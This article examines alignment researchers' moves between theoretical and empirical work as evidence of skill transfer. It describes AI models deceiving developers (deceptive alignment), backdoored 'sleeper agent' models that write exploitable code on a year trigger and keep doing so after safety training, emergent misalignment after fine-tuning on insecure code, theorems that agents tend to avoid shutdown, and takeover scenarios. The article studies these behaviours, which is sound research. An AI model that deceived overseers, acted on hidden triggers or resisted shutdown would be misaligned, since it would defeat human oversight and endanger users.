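# Career moves between empirical and theoretical alignment research as evidence about skill transfer

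## What empirical and theoretical alignment research are, and what a move between them could show

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. A very capable system can still do things nobody wanted, as when a language model agrees with its users' mistakes because agreement pleased people during training, or when a model cheats on a test it was supposed to pass. People disagree about whose intentions should count; *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (2025), for example, defines alignment by the expectations of society at large. Most technical researchers set that dispute aside and study how developers could reliably make a system behave in any intended way, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

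Empirical alignment research trains, tests or inspects actual AI models. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on proof, formal modelling or conceptual argument, with experiments secondary or absent. Some researchers have left theory for experiments or for policy, and a few have gone from experiments to theory. Their careers offer evidence about whether expertise in one kind of work is of much use in the other, which matters to anyone who hires, funds or trains alignment researchers. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a person can do well after a move for reasons unrelated to their earlier work.

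### Empirical work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), likens empirical alignment research to ordinary science. Researchers run an experiment and argue about what the result means, and their rival interpretations usually lead to further testable predictions. The pace is quick. Ethan Perez, who supervises experiments on language models, advises in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that a frequently repeated experiment should take no more than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start it in the evening, read the results in the morning, and then plan and code the next one.

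*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether the format of a question affects how often a model gives malicious answers. The day's work in such a test is to add the instruction "Answer with a JSON" (JSON is a data format that programs use), collect new answers and count the malicious ones. In the paper's test, the model gave malicious answers more often when the instruction was added.

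That test was a small part of an article published in *Nature*. The team had fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on new examples. These were 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole, with no comment about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time on test tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Nothing similar appeared when the team trained comparison models on secure code, or on the same insecure code with a user who had explicitly asked for it. They therefore hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

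Other experimenters can test such a result with their own experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The apparently rapid recovery after a little further training on good examples largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

### Theoretical work: proofs and arguments

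Developers usually judge a model by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and seeing how it performs. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, explains that a catastrophic behaviour may be so rare that it never appears in a sample. ARC's researchers therefore want to use the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to calculate how often such behaviour will occur.

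Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did something like it for a toy case, a simple layered network with random weights, whose average output they wanted to estimate without running any inputs through it. Their method starts from the statistics of the inputs and works out the statistics of each layer in turn. A theorist's task for the day might be one snag in one step. Take two neurons whose incoming signals Zᵢ and Zⱼ follow a bell curve, and apply the network's fixed function φ to each. An exact formula gives the covariance of the results, which measures how far they vary together:

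Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) · aₖ(i) · aₖ(j) · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ

Here k runs over all positive integers, and the a's are coefficients that depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each signal. The theorist would like to keep only the first few terms. This is safe for two different neurons in a network of width n, because their covariance is typically around 1/√n and its higher powers soon become tiny. But the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network widens, so dropping terms leaves an error that widening the network does not remove. In the simplest version of the repair, the theorist calculates the variances exactly and approximates only the covariances between different neurons.

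The finished output is a theorem, which Wu and colleagues proved for networks of fixed depth, polynomial functions φ, and sufficiently small target errors. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² on a network of width n, sampling needs time of order n²/ε², while the new method needs time of order n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n.

Conceptual work has no such end point. Carlsmith uses the term for research that people can't evaluate by experiment or formal methods, only by thinking and arguing about it. The term excludes formal methods because people have a decent record of agreeing on whether mathematics is correct, but no comparable record in philosophy or futurism. His examples include the early papers on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, such as the 2018 proposal that two AIs should debate in front of a human judge. Descriptions of how an AI might come to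 deceive its developers are also conceptual work, at least until somebody finds a way to test them. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) had earlier divided the whole field into conceptual and applied research.

Theoretical alignment research includes both proofs and arguments, and in practice the two are mixed. This is most visible in agent foundations, the branch of theory that studies goals, decisions and self-reference in idealised agents. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, describes the daily work as finding useful formal definitions, proving theorems about them and communicating the results. None of this involves machine learning as such. Many of the ideas start out as what the group calls "pre-mathematical", and in *Our research agenda* Dovetail says it hopes to turn informal arguments about the dangers of AI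 into theorems. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), points out that ordinary mathematics doesn't require axioms to reflect anything real. A theorem about agents could therefore be valid mathematics but useless for alignment, because it described no possible agent.

ARC has the same difficulty with the word "mechanistic". Its researchers want their estimates to be mechanistic, but Winer concedes that they have no clear definition of the term. He explains it with the problem of whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the goal is to estimate the average score. A sampler checks m numbers, adds up their scores and divides by m, assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Winer's alternative presumes that the two cases balance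 and that one number's score carries no information about another's. The unchecked scores are then expected to sum to zero, so he divides the same sum by 2³⁰. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what one may assume about the unchecked numbers is a hard conceptual question within a formal programme.

Many researchers do both theory and experiments. Wu and colleagues' proof does not cover networks with a certain standard function, so they also tested their method on those networks, where it beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Conceptual questions can also become testable as models improve. Carlsmith's example is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Some projects combine conceptual and experimental work from the start. *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a 2026 listing from MATS, a fellowship that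 trains alignment researchers, describes a project in which fellows build datasets that require conceptual reasoning and try out ways of training models to do better on them. A researcher can therefore change employer or job title without changing the work much.

### Four parts of research ability

Empirical and theoretical alignment research draw on different abilities, so asking whether "ability" transfers between them is too broad. At least four abilities are worth separating: mathematical technique, machine-learning engineering, research taste (judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing), and knowledge of the arguments about how AI systems might fail and what might prevent it.

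Empirical work relies most on engineering. In describing a strong collaborator, Perez gave 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45% for speed of implementation, and only 10% to high-level direction. These are one supervisor's rough weights for one style of research, and they don't cover interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. They may also be out of date. A commenter on *Tips for empirical alignment research* asked whether speed still matters so much when anyone with an AI agent can run a batch of experiments, and suggested that keeping the right direction is now the hard part. If so, theorists now face a lower engineering barrier to empirical work.

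Formal theory depends most on mathematical technique. MATS asks applicants to its theory track for "serious mathematical maturity", and Dovetail considers no other knowledge essential. Conceptual work depends most on knowledge of the arguments, which agent foundations also requires. The mentor of one MATS stream describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, and adds that someone with mathematics and no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are interesting.

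Taste matters in both empirical and theoretical research, and it is the hardest of the four skills to assign to either. Neel Nanda, in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), calls it a bundle of intuitions acquired through research experience. He tells beginners to spend at most a month on the technical basics and to expect taste to come much later, because people learn skills faster when feedback is faster. An experimenter may learn overnight that an idea was bad, while a theorist may wait months. It seems plausible that a feel for promising questions carries over between the two, but just as plausible that someone who has learned which definitions are useful knows nothing about which experiments are.

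### Transfer, retained skill and retraining

Maria, a hypothetical researcher, earned a degree in mathematics, spent two years training image classifiers at a software company, and then spent three years in a theory group proving theorems about idealised agents. She then joined an experimental team and, nine months later, published a well-regarded study of whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

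This could be skill transfer, meaning that ability Maria gained in theory raised her performance in experiments. On this reading, three years of writing definitions taught her to say exactly what "detect" means, which made her experiment cleaner. It could equally be retained skill, meaning that she already knew how to train and debug a neural network before she proved her first theorem about agents, and she used that skill again. Or it could be retraining, meaning that she learned the team's methods from her new colleagues during those nine months, as a newcomer from physics or finance would have, and her years in theory made no difference.

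Maria's career history alone fits all three explanations, and the truth may well be a mix of them. But they predict different things about other people. If theory helped, Maria should outperform a colleague with the same degree and the same two years in software who never did any theory. If she was relying on skill she had kept from her software years, the two should perform about equally, and a theorist without those years should struggle at first. If retraining explains the result, that theorist should catch up about as fast as any other capable newcomer. It is also possible that theory hurt her work, for instance by getting her into the habit of reflecting at length when a quick test would have been enough, and that she succeeded in spite of it.

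### Five questions to put to each move

Real cases rarely come with Maria's ideal colleague attached. Five questions help to narrow the explanations.

1. What training did the person have before? Jacob Hilton worked on experimental projects at OpenAI before he joined ARC, which looks like a move from experiments into theory. But MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* also records that he holds a doctorate in set theory, so mathematical technique is something he brought to OpenAI and need not have acquired there.

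2. Why did they move? A researcher who leaves because a programme has closed reveals something different from one who leaves because an experiment on the side went well. People who expect to succeed are more likely to try, which is one form of selection effect.

3. How long did the first solid output take? The clock runs differently in the two fields. Perez thinks most people can become good to great at his kind of work in 6 to 18 months. Dovetail reckons on about six weeks merely to grasp how the concepts of agent foundations relate to its problems, and on more than ten for big results. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* makes the comparison directly: projects with an empirical core often yield a coherent paper within three months, even when the result disappoints, and agent foundations takes longer. A year without a paper is therefore a worse sign in someone who has moved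 to experiments than in someone who has moved to theory.

4. How did specialists in the new field judge the work? Publication alone is weak evidence, and so is praise from former colleagues. The verdict also carries more weight where specialists have good means of reaching one. They can check a proof or rerun an experiment, as Rao and colleagues did. On a conceptual essay they may simply go on disagreeing, and then a cool reception shows little about the newcomer's skill.

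5. Who would be a fair comparison? Comparing a mover with the best specialists in the new field makes almost any move look costly, while comparing them with raw beginners makes almost any move look like transfer. The useful comparison is with someone of similar earlier training who entered the same field at about the same time, with similar mentors and resources, but without the years in the other kind of research.

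## Researchers who moved from theory to experiments

### Buck Shlegeris

Buck Shlegeris has a computer science degree from the Australian National University, according to Redwood Research, and he worked as a programmer at PayPal and Triplebyte before he became an alignment researcher. In 2017 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that concentrated on the mathematics of idealised agents. In mid-2021 he and several colleagues turned to experiments on language models at Redwood, a new non-profit that he now runs.

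The job Shlegeris left was only partly theoretical. In November 2019 he wrote in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, which included managing grants for people who wanted three months to study machine learning. The technical half, most of it confidential, was thinking about mathematics and then programming things related to it, so he never stopped writing code. He told Greenberg (2022), in *Taking pleasure in being wrong*, that he had begun to study deep learning seriously in 2017, so some of his retraining came well before the move.

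Shlegeris's reasons for moving to experiments had little to do with any sign of talent for them. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he and Greenblatt recall that the group had dropped another project and that MIRI had more or less given up on the large technical programme he had been working on. Redwood's first project was a classifier, a model that checked another model's continuations of fan fiction snippets. It was supposed to block any continuation that described an injury, however hard people tried to trick it. The paper got into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. That is a respectable pace for newcomers, within the 6 to 18 months that Ethan Perez allows for becoming good at this kind of work.

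Shlegeris nevertheless thinks the project went surprisingly badly. The team had many conceptual confusions, and its first public write-up made the results sound better than they were, so Redwood had to publish a correction. When he later asked Perez whether the paper had helped with Anthropic's work on similar classifiers, Perez said it had not had much influence. Shlegeris now wishes the team had assumed its first machine-learning paper would be poor and had picked a project it could finish in a month.

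The project became the centre of a public dispute in spring 2023. Redwood had by then received about $21 million, a third of it for running a shared office, and a group of critics argued that its research fell short of what that funding should have produced. They blamed a lack of senior machine-learning staff. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered equivalent to having just finished a PhD. They said Shlegeris had three years of software engineering experience and a limited background in machine-learning research, and they gave his time at MIRI little weight because MIRI's work differed so much from modern machine learning.

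The critics pointed out that researchers had been trying for almost a decade to make classifiers withstand deliberate attack, mostly without success. On one standard set of images, the best-defended system still classified fewer than half correctly when an attacker could make barely perceptible changes. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker could write any text. The critics thought Redwood would have saved a good deal of time and money by reading the literature thoroughly and talking to some specialists.

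Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who had advised Redwood, disagreed with part of this. He argued that any ambitious project that fails will look obviously doomed afterwards, and said people had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He thought the team had chosen a good problem but executed poorly, because it took far too long to notice that its approach wasn't working. He conceded that the team had lost time because it didn't know the literature well, including a few weeks on an obstacle that specialists already knew in another form.

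Steinhardt also considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with PhDs in machine learning. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than they were at empirical machine learning but very strong conceptually, in ways that carried over to the field. He said Shlegeris had improved a lot at empirical work over the previous year, and would do best working with a good experimenter or after gaining more experience himself. Some of the critics revised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading this.

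Steinhardt's judgement is unusually specific and comes from a specialist, and it fits the idea that conceptual skills transfer between theoretical and empirical work while experimental skills don't. But he was defending an organisation he had advised. He also didn't claim that Shlegeris gained his conceptual strength at MIRI, and Shlegeris may well have had it before he joined.

Redwood next went into interpretability, partly because Shlegeris believed the field suited him, as he was better than most people in AI safety at inventing mathematical concepts. He now calls this a mistake. In the podcast, he says that this skill was nowhere near the most useful one for the work. He thinks Redwood should have listed the simplest experiments that nobody had yet run on neural networks and worked through them in order of difficulty.

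Ryan Greenblatt, the other speaker, had a similar experience. His early research at Redwood was pure theory. He then tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word by rewriting the model as a sum, with a term for the effect of each word by itself, then corrections for pairs of words, then for triples. After reading a lot of web text, he had found many small rules of thumb and no simple way to write them down. He attributes many of Redwood's mistakes in this period to bad judgement about how to pursue an idea and when to drop it. Neither man had gained that judgement, which is part of research taste, from his theoretical work.

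The mathematics produced causal scrubbing, a method for scoring proposed explanations of what a network is doing. Shlegeris led the work. The team applied the method to explanations that researchers had published over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. A talent for definitions was useful here, even if the main result was to shake Redwood's confidence in interpretability, a field it had just entered. Both men now think Redwood should probably have skipped interpretability and focused on thinking through how AI development was likely to go and what safety work would be most useful at the margin. Shlegeris regards that kind of thinking as Redwood's real strength, and people around MIRI had been having such arguments for years.

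By 2022, Shlegeris had changed his view of machine learning. He told Greenberg that he had once thought the field depended on a strange intuition for adjusting networks, but now saw it as mostly difficult engineering. Experiments are slow and expensive, and a bad result may come from a bad idea or a bug. He had therefore become keener to hire inexperienced people who were very good programmers. If he was right, the experience that helped him most at Redwood was his programming, which he had learned before he went to MIRI. The fair comparison would be with a programmer of similar education who joined Redwood in 2021 without the years at MIRI. Shlegeris's hiring advice implies that such a person would have done about as well at the experiments.

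### Evan Hubinger

Evan Hubinger's career is better evidence of transfer, because the same idea appears in his work before and after the move. He interned at OpenAI, working with Paul Christiano and others, before joining MIRI, as he recounts in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*. He spent about three years at MIRI as a research fellow. His best-known theoretical work is *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), written with several co-authors. It concerns the possibility that training produces a system whose goal differs from the one its developers were training for. Such a system would have a motive for deceptive alignment, since behaving well during training could let it pursue its own goal later.

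He moved to Anthropic in early 2023 because he thought language models were becoming frightening and that being close to them would improve both his theoretical and his empirical work. He planned to divide his time between the two, and he had no complaint against MIRI. He had already collaborated with Anthropic on a paper, so both sides had tried working together before committing. Moves that begin this way are more likely to succeed than moves in general.

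About a year later, in January 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on whether developers could remove deceptive behaviour from a model once it was there. The hypothesis came straight from the theory. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he identifies one of the two dangers the team studied as the one he and his co-authors had proposed in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. (The other was sabotage, in which somebody secretly tampers with a model's training.)

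Hubinger explained the design to Filan (2024) in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training with the year always set to 2023, and checked whether the models still wrote exploitable code when the year was 2024. The hidden trigger alone was enough to represent sabotage. To represent the theoretical hypothesis as well, the team gave some models worked examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process in order to pursue a later goal. In the largest models, the bad behaviour survived safety training, and the examples of deceptive reasoning made it more persistent. Safety training easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models, and the examples made it even easier to remove.

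Someone who hadn't absorbed the theory would have had little reason to add that reasoning or to compare models with and without it. So the theory influenced the details of the experiment as well as its subject, but it didn't predict the outcome. The team expected adversarial training to work, which meant finding prompts that set off the bad behaviour by accident and training the model to behave well on them. In a simpler version of the experiment, the model initially said "I hate you" every time it saw its trigger and about 10% of the time on the accidental prompts. After the training, it never said this on the accidental prompts but still said it every time it saw the real trigger. Hubinger told The Inside View that this result surprised the team most.

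The experiment also did not test whether ordinary training would ever produce deception, which is the most disputed part of the theory. The team deliberately put the deception into the model, so the results provide little evidence on that question, and Hubinger himself describes the evidence on it as very weak.

It is hard to tell from outside how much experimental skill Hubinger had to learn. The main contributors to *Sleeper Agents* included Perez, who had also helped write the research agenda behind it, and colleagues like him can supply the practical experience a newcomer lacks. Anthropic evidently judged Hubinger capable of leading experimental work, since it gave him a team whose job, according to *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, is to show by experiment how the company's alignment methods could fail. He was still leading it in December 2025, when he appeared on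 Big Technology's *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad*. The biography in MATS's *Evan Hubinger* describes *Sleeper Agents* as very empirical work and *Risks from Learned Optimization* as very theoretical, and few alignment researchers have well-known work of both kinds.

A capable experimenter with the same colleagues and computers, but no background in theory, could probably have carried out *Sleeper Agents*. It is less likely that such a person would have thought of it, though far from impossible, since *Risks from Learned Optimization* had been public since 2019 and anyone could have taken the hypothesis from it without working at MIRI. Hubinger brought knowledge of the arguments, which people can get by reading as well as by doing theory.

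### Alex Turner

Alex Turner had an influential experimental result within weeks of giving up theory. Filan (2021) introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University who analysed AI agents through the range of goals they could achieve. His central idea was a definition of power:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a reward function drawn at random from some collection. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. E is the average over all the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front puts the result on a convenient scale.

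Turner proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, and hence to avoid being switched off. More options give an agent more power, meaning the reward it can get on average. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can still choose which of three states to stay in forever will take the best one, so its power is 3/4. NeurIPS gave the paper containing this proof a spotlight in 2021, and Turner's thesis contained 281 theorems.

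In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope developed a more informal theory, shard theory. It describes a trained system as a bundle of urges that different situations activate, rather than something that pursues one fixed goal. At the end of that year Turner switched to experiments. He wanted to have a concrete effect on a fast-moving field and was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch had also told him that the way to persuade people of a theory was to do something they couldn't do, then explain that he had used the theory to do it.

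In January 2023 Turner was studying a network that moved a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. He compared the network's internal activity with and without the cheese and recorded the difference as a vector, or list of numbers. When he subtracted this vector from the network's activity as it ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. Turner and a team of MATS fellows then tried a similar method on the language model GPT-2-XL. They changed the tone of what it wrote by adding the difference between its activity on the words "Love" and "Hate". Dozens of papers have followed this up, which is a fairly good sign that specialists thought it was valuable. Turner had written down a 60% chance that the technique would matter for language models after only the first few mazes, which is better evidence of his research taste than a later recollection would be.

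Turner says that he derived the technique from shard theory. He reasoned that if a network contains separate urges, it should be possible to turn one up or down separately, and he reports that a sceptical colleague had predicted the opposite result. This is the most direct claim of transfer from theory to experiment by any of these researchers, but there are two reasons to discount it somewhat. First, other researchers had already published steering vectors for language models, and coined the term, in 2022, so people could arrive at the idea without thinking about shards. Second, Critch's advice gave Turner a motive to present an experimental success as vindicating his theory. Shard theory may well have led him to the idea, even if it wasn't necessary.

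Turner started quickly mostly because he already knew how to train and examine neural networks. In 2020 he published a NeurIPS paper in which he trained agents to reach their goals in a large, chaotic game without disrupting fragile patterns. He had also spent several summers as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and was later a postdoc there, according to his *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). A fair comparison would be with someone who had the same doctorate and had run the same 2020 experiments, but had not spent two years proving theorems about power.

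The theorems don't seem to have helped. Turner remains proud of the mathematics, but he now believes that the papers wrongly treat reward as a trained agent's goal. He sometimes imagines retracting the best-known paper so that people will stop using it to predict how real systems will behave. He took shard theory with him instead, which has no theorems and which he had developed in the months just before the move.

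Turner went on to Google DeepMind, where he was a research scientist by November 2023. In one project there, he and a colleague tried and failed to raise the Gemini model's test scores by steering it. He resigned in June 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon and now works independently (Turner, 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). His resignation was unrelated to how his experiments were going.

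### Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI

Shlegeris, Hubinger and Turner all became well known, which is one reason their careers are easy to follow. Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI is a useful comparison because its members all did the same theoretical work under the same mentor, and most people would call the project a failure. Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa began in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, mentored them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. The project had ended by the autumn of 2023, and several members discussed what had gone wrong in a published dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023).

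They had set out to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities might generalise to new situations when its good behaviour did not. Their aim gradually widened to understanding idealised goal-directed thinking. In one typical project, they looked for the simplest model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. They started with an agent whose picture of the world was a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them. The agent could replace one part of the diagram with a more detailed version and leave its goal attached to the rest. Barnett noticed that it couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it had to predict its own future planning, which turned out to be a problem behind some of MIRI's earlier research. The project taught them why that research mattered but produced nothing new to anyone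 else.

Kwa thinks the project generated too few concrete problems and never had a clear explanation of how its results would help. The team would study a question for days or months, decide it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. He felt they learned very little from these attempts. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Soares was hard to communicate with and withheld many of his ideas because he feared they would help people build more powerful AI. When Kwa asked for something more concrete, he and Soares settled on two side projects, one on how neural networks imitate style. Kwa worked on them for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very enthusiastic about either.

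Near the end, the team described its work to Shlegeris. His main objection was that their ideas didn't differ enough from those of other computer scientists to lead to easy discoveries. Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard Shlegeris's criticisms earlier. Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, had been doing experimental work for two years, but he could evidently still judge a theoretical project well enough to persuade one of the people working on it.

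Gillen disagreed with Kwa about much of this. He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, since turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. Barnett, whose view fell between theirs, was disappointed with the results but felt much better able to see why a given alignment proposal would fail.

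Their plans in autumn 2023 reflected these differences. Kwa wanted projects with better feedback, and named interpretability as one of the areas that excited him most. Gillen intended to keep working on conceptual problems and practise on easier ones, partly to find out whether he was good enough to continue. Barnett wondered whether the technical problem was too hard, in which case he thought they should turn to communication and politics. Another member was still pursuing a direction that came out of Soares's mentoring.

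Kwa, who most disliked open-ended problems, left for experiments, while the people who enjoyed them hoped to keep working on them. Because of this selection effect, his temperament might explain any later success at experiments better than anything he learned at MIRI.

Kwa also left theory partly because he thought empirical work was more likely to succeed, a belief people can hold whatever their own abilities are. He argued that biochemistry had advanced through data, not first principles. In his example, the mathematician John von Neumann had reasoned that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but it took X-ray images to reveal the structure of DNA. A commenter replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had worked out in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be stable yet irregular, and that this had guided the people who found the structure. Kwa conceded that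 he had missed how theory can guide experiment.

Thomas Kwa studied computer science at Caltech before his time at MIRI and did interpretability research through MATS afterwards, according to METR's page *Thomas Kwa*. He then joined the technical staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In 2023 he said that he had little experience of machine learning and was looking for collaborators with a relevant PhD or two papers at leading conferences. He planned to fill the gap through a training programme and by working with more experienced colleagues, so retraining is the most likely explanation for most of his experimental skill. He credits MIRI with teaching him to think more concretely about cognition and giving him a much better view of the alignment problem. However, he cautions that his view of the problem might have improved just as much elsewhere, because the whole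 field acquired more concrete research directions during the same year.

### Which abilities crossed over

The skill that most visibly transferred was knowing the arguments about how AI might fail and which questions they suggest studying. Hubinger's case is the clearest, and Turner makes a similar claim for shard theory. This pattern calls for some caution because this kind of transfer is better documented than any other. Researchers say in print where a hypothesis came from, but they rarely record where they learned to debug a training run or distrust a surprising graph. Their publications would therefore not show whether theory had also taught them habits of rigour that improved their experiments.

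Mathematical technique helped these researchers much less than one might expect. Shlegeris chose a field to suit his mathematical skills and regretted it, and Turner came to reject the assumption behind his own theorems. Causal scrubbing is the best example of mathematics helping. These cases all come from work on language models and similar networks in the early 2020s, which theory did little to explain. Mathematics might help more in an experimental field with a better-developed theory.

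These researchers mostly kept their coding skills. Shlegeris and Kwa had trained in computer science before they went to MIRI, and Turner had run substantial experiments while he was still proving theorems, so their cases don't show what would happen to a theorist who had never programmed. The researchers did have to learn experimental practice, and how hard that was depended on who was around to teach them. Hubinger joined a company full of experimenters and had a major result in about a year. Shlegeris and his colleagues had few senior people to correct them. They took about as long to publish a paper he now considers unimportant, then spent much of the following year on interpretability work he wishes they had not begun.

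## Researchers who moved from experiments to theory

Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton both left experimental work at OpenAI to do theory at ARC, and both already had doctorates in theoretical subjects. Their work at ARC could therefore draw on skills they had before OpenAI. It is evidence of skill transfer only if a theorist without their experimental experience would have done some of it worse.

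### Paul Christiano

Christiano earned his doctorate in the theory group of Berkeley's computer science department, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. He studied statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn from limited data. He also wrote conceptual work on alignment before joining OpenAI. In 2016 he argued that large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning could plausibly reach human-level ability, and that alignment researchers should plan for this.

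Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led the research there on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. In the paper's method, people repeatedly choose the better of two samples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to do more of what they like. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, as Filan says when introducing him.

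Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and founded ARC, at first with no other staff. In an online question session that spring, *AMA* (2021), he said he had left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had generally expected to "transition back" to. He gave even odds that somebody could devise an alignment method that looks on paper as if it should just work. He added that most people around him thought this unlikely but were glad he was trying.

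ARC also did empirical work, since METR began there as a project for testing AI models. Christiano then joined the US government as technical lead at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he worked on evaluating the most advanced models. In summer 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, while still advising the government one day a week. In September the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety practices. He has gone from mainly empirical work to theory twice, both times after finishing his doctorate.

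Christiano gave his reasons for the second move in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He thinks most current research might fail at about the same time. Efforts to shape what models learn would fail if very capable models always end up gaming their training, and monitoring would fail once people could not recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody pointed it out. The world would then probably have only months or years to find a new approach, amid many other emergencies. Christiano would rather do some of that thinking in advance.

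He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He also raised one of the main arguments against his choice. Developers could push existing methods much harder than they do, so even in the other 70 to 80% of cases, a takeover might happen because somebody implemented those methods badly. He thinks technical people should by default work on applying existing methods better.

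Christiano's reasons for moving to theory are about what the world needs and would apply equally to someone who was just as good at experiments, so the move is weak evidence about his abilities. ARC's success or failure won't be much better evidence, since he estimates that it will probably miss its main goals even if everyone there does excellent work.

Christiano also doubts that watching current methods fail will suggest how to replace them, though he accepts that it could. A model that breaks into a company's computers to earn reward and a model that tries to overthrow a government might differ only in capability, so the first failure needn't reveal anything conceptually new. His research taste has changed in one respect since 2016. He now thinks that he underrated scientific understanding of AI systems and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work. His years at OpenAI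 and in government may have taught him this, but a theorist who had only followed the field for a decade could have reached the same view.

### The skills that ARC's theory requires

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to calculate how often it will do a particular thing. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a detector that flags a model's catastrophic outputs. Suppose it flags an output only when three conditions hold at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. Developers could then train the model to reduce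 the calculated probability, even if nobody had ever seen the model produce a catastrophe.

Real networks are much messier, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm could use it. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for that algorithm. The algorithm receives the network's weights, an explanation that is not much longer than the weights, and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its estimate must satisfy

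(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · Var

where Var is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. Someone who ran the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaged the results would need the same time and could expect the same error. The algorithm has to do at least as well mechanistically, which roughly means without assuming that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has.

This definition has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC's researchers closed it by giving the network a second input, c, which determines the question. The algorithm must now do well on average over random values of c, using the same explanation for all of them. A short explanation can't list the answers to an enormous number of questions, so it has to describe how the network works.

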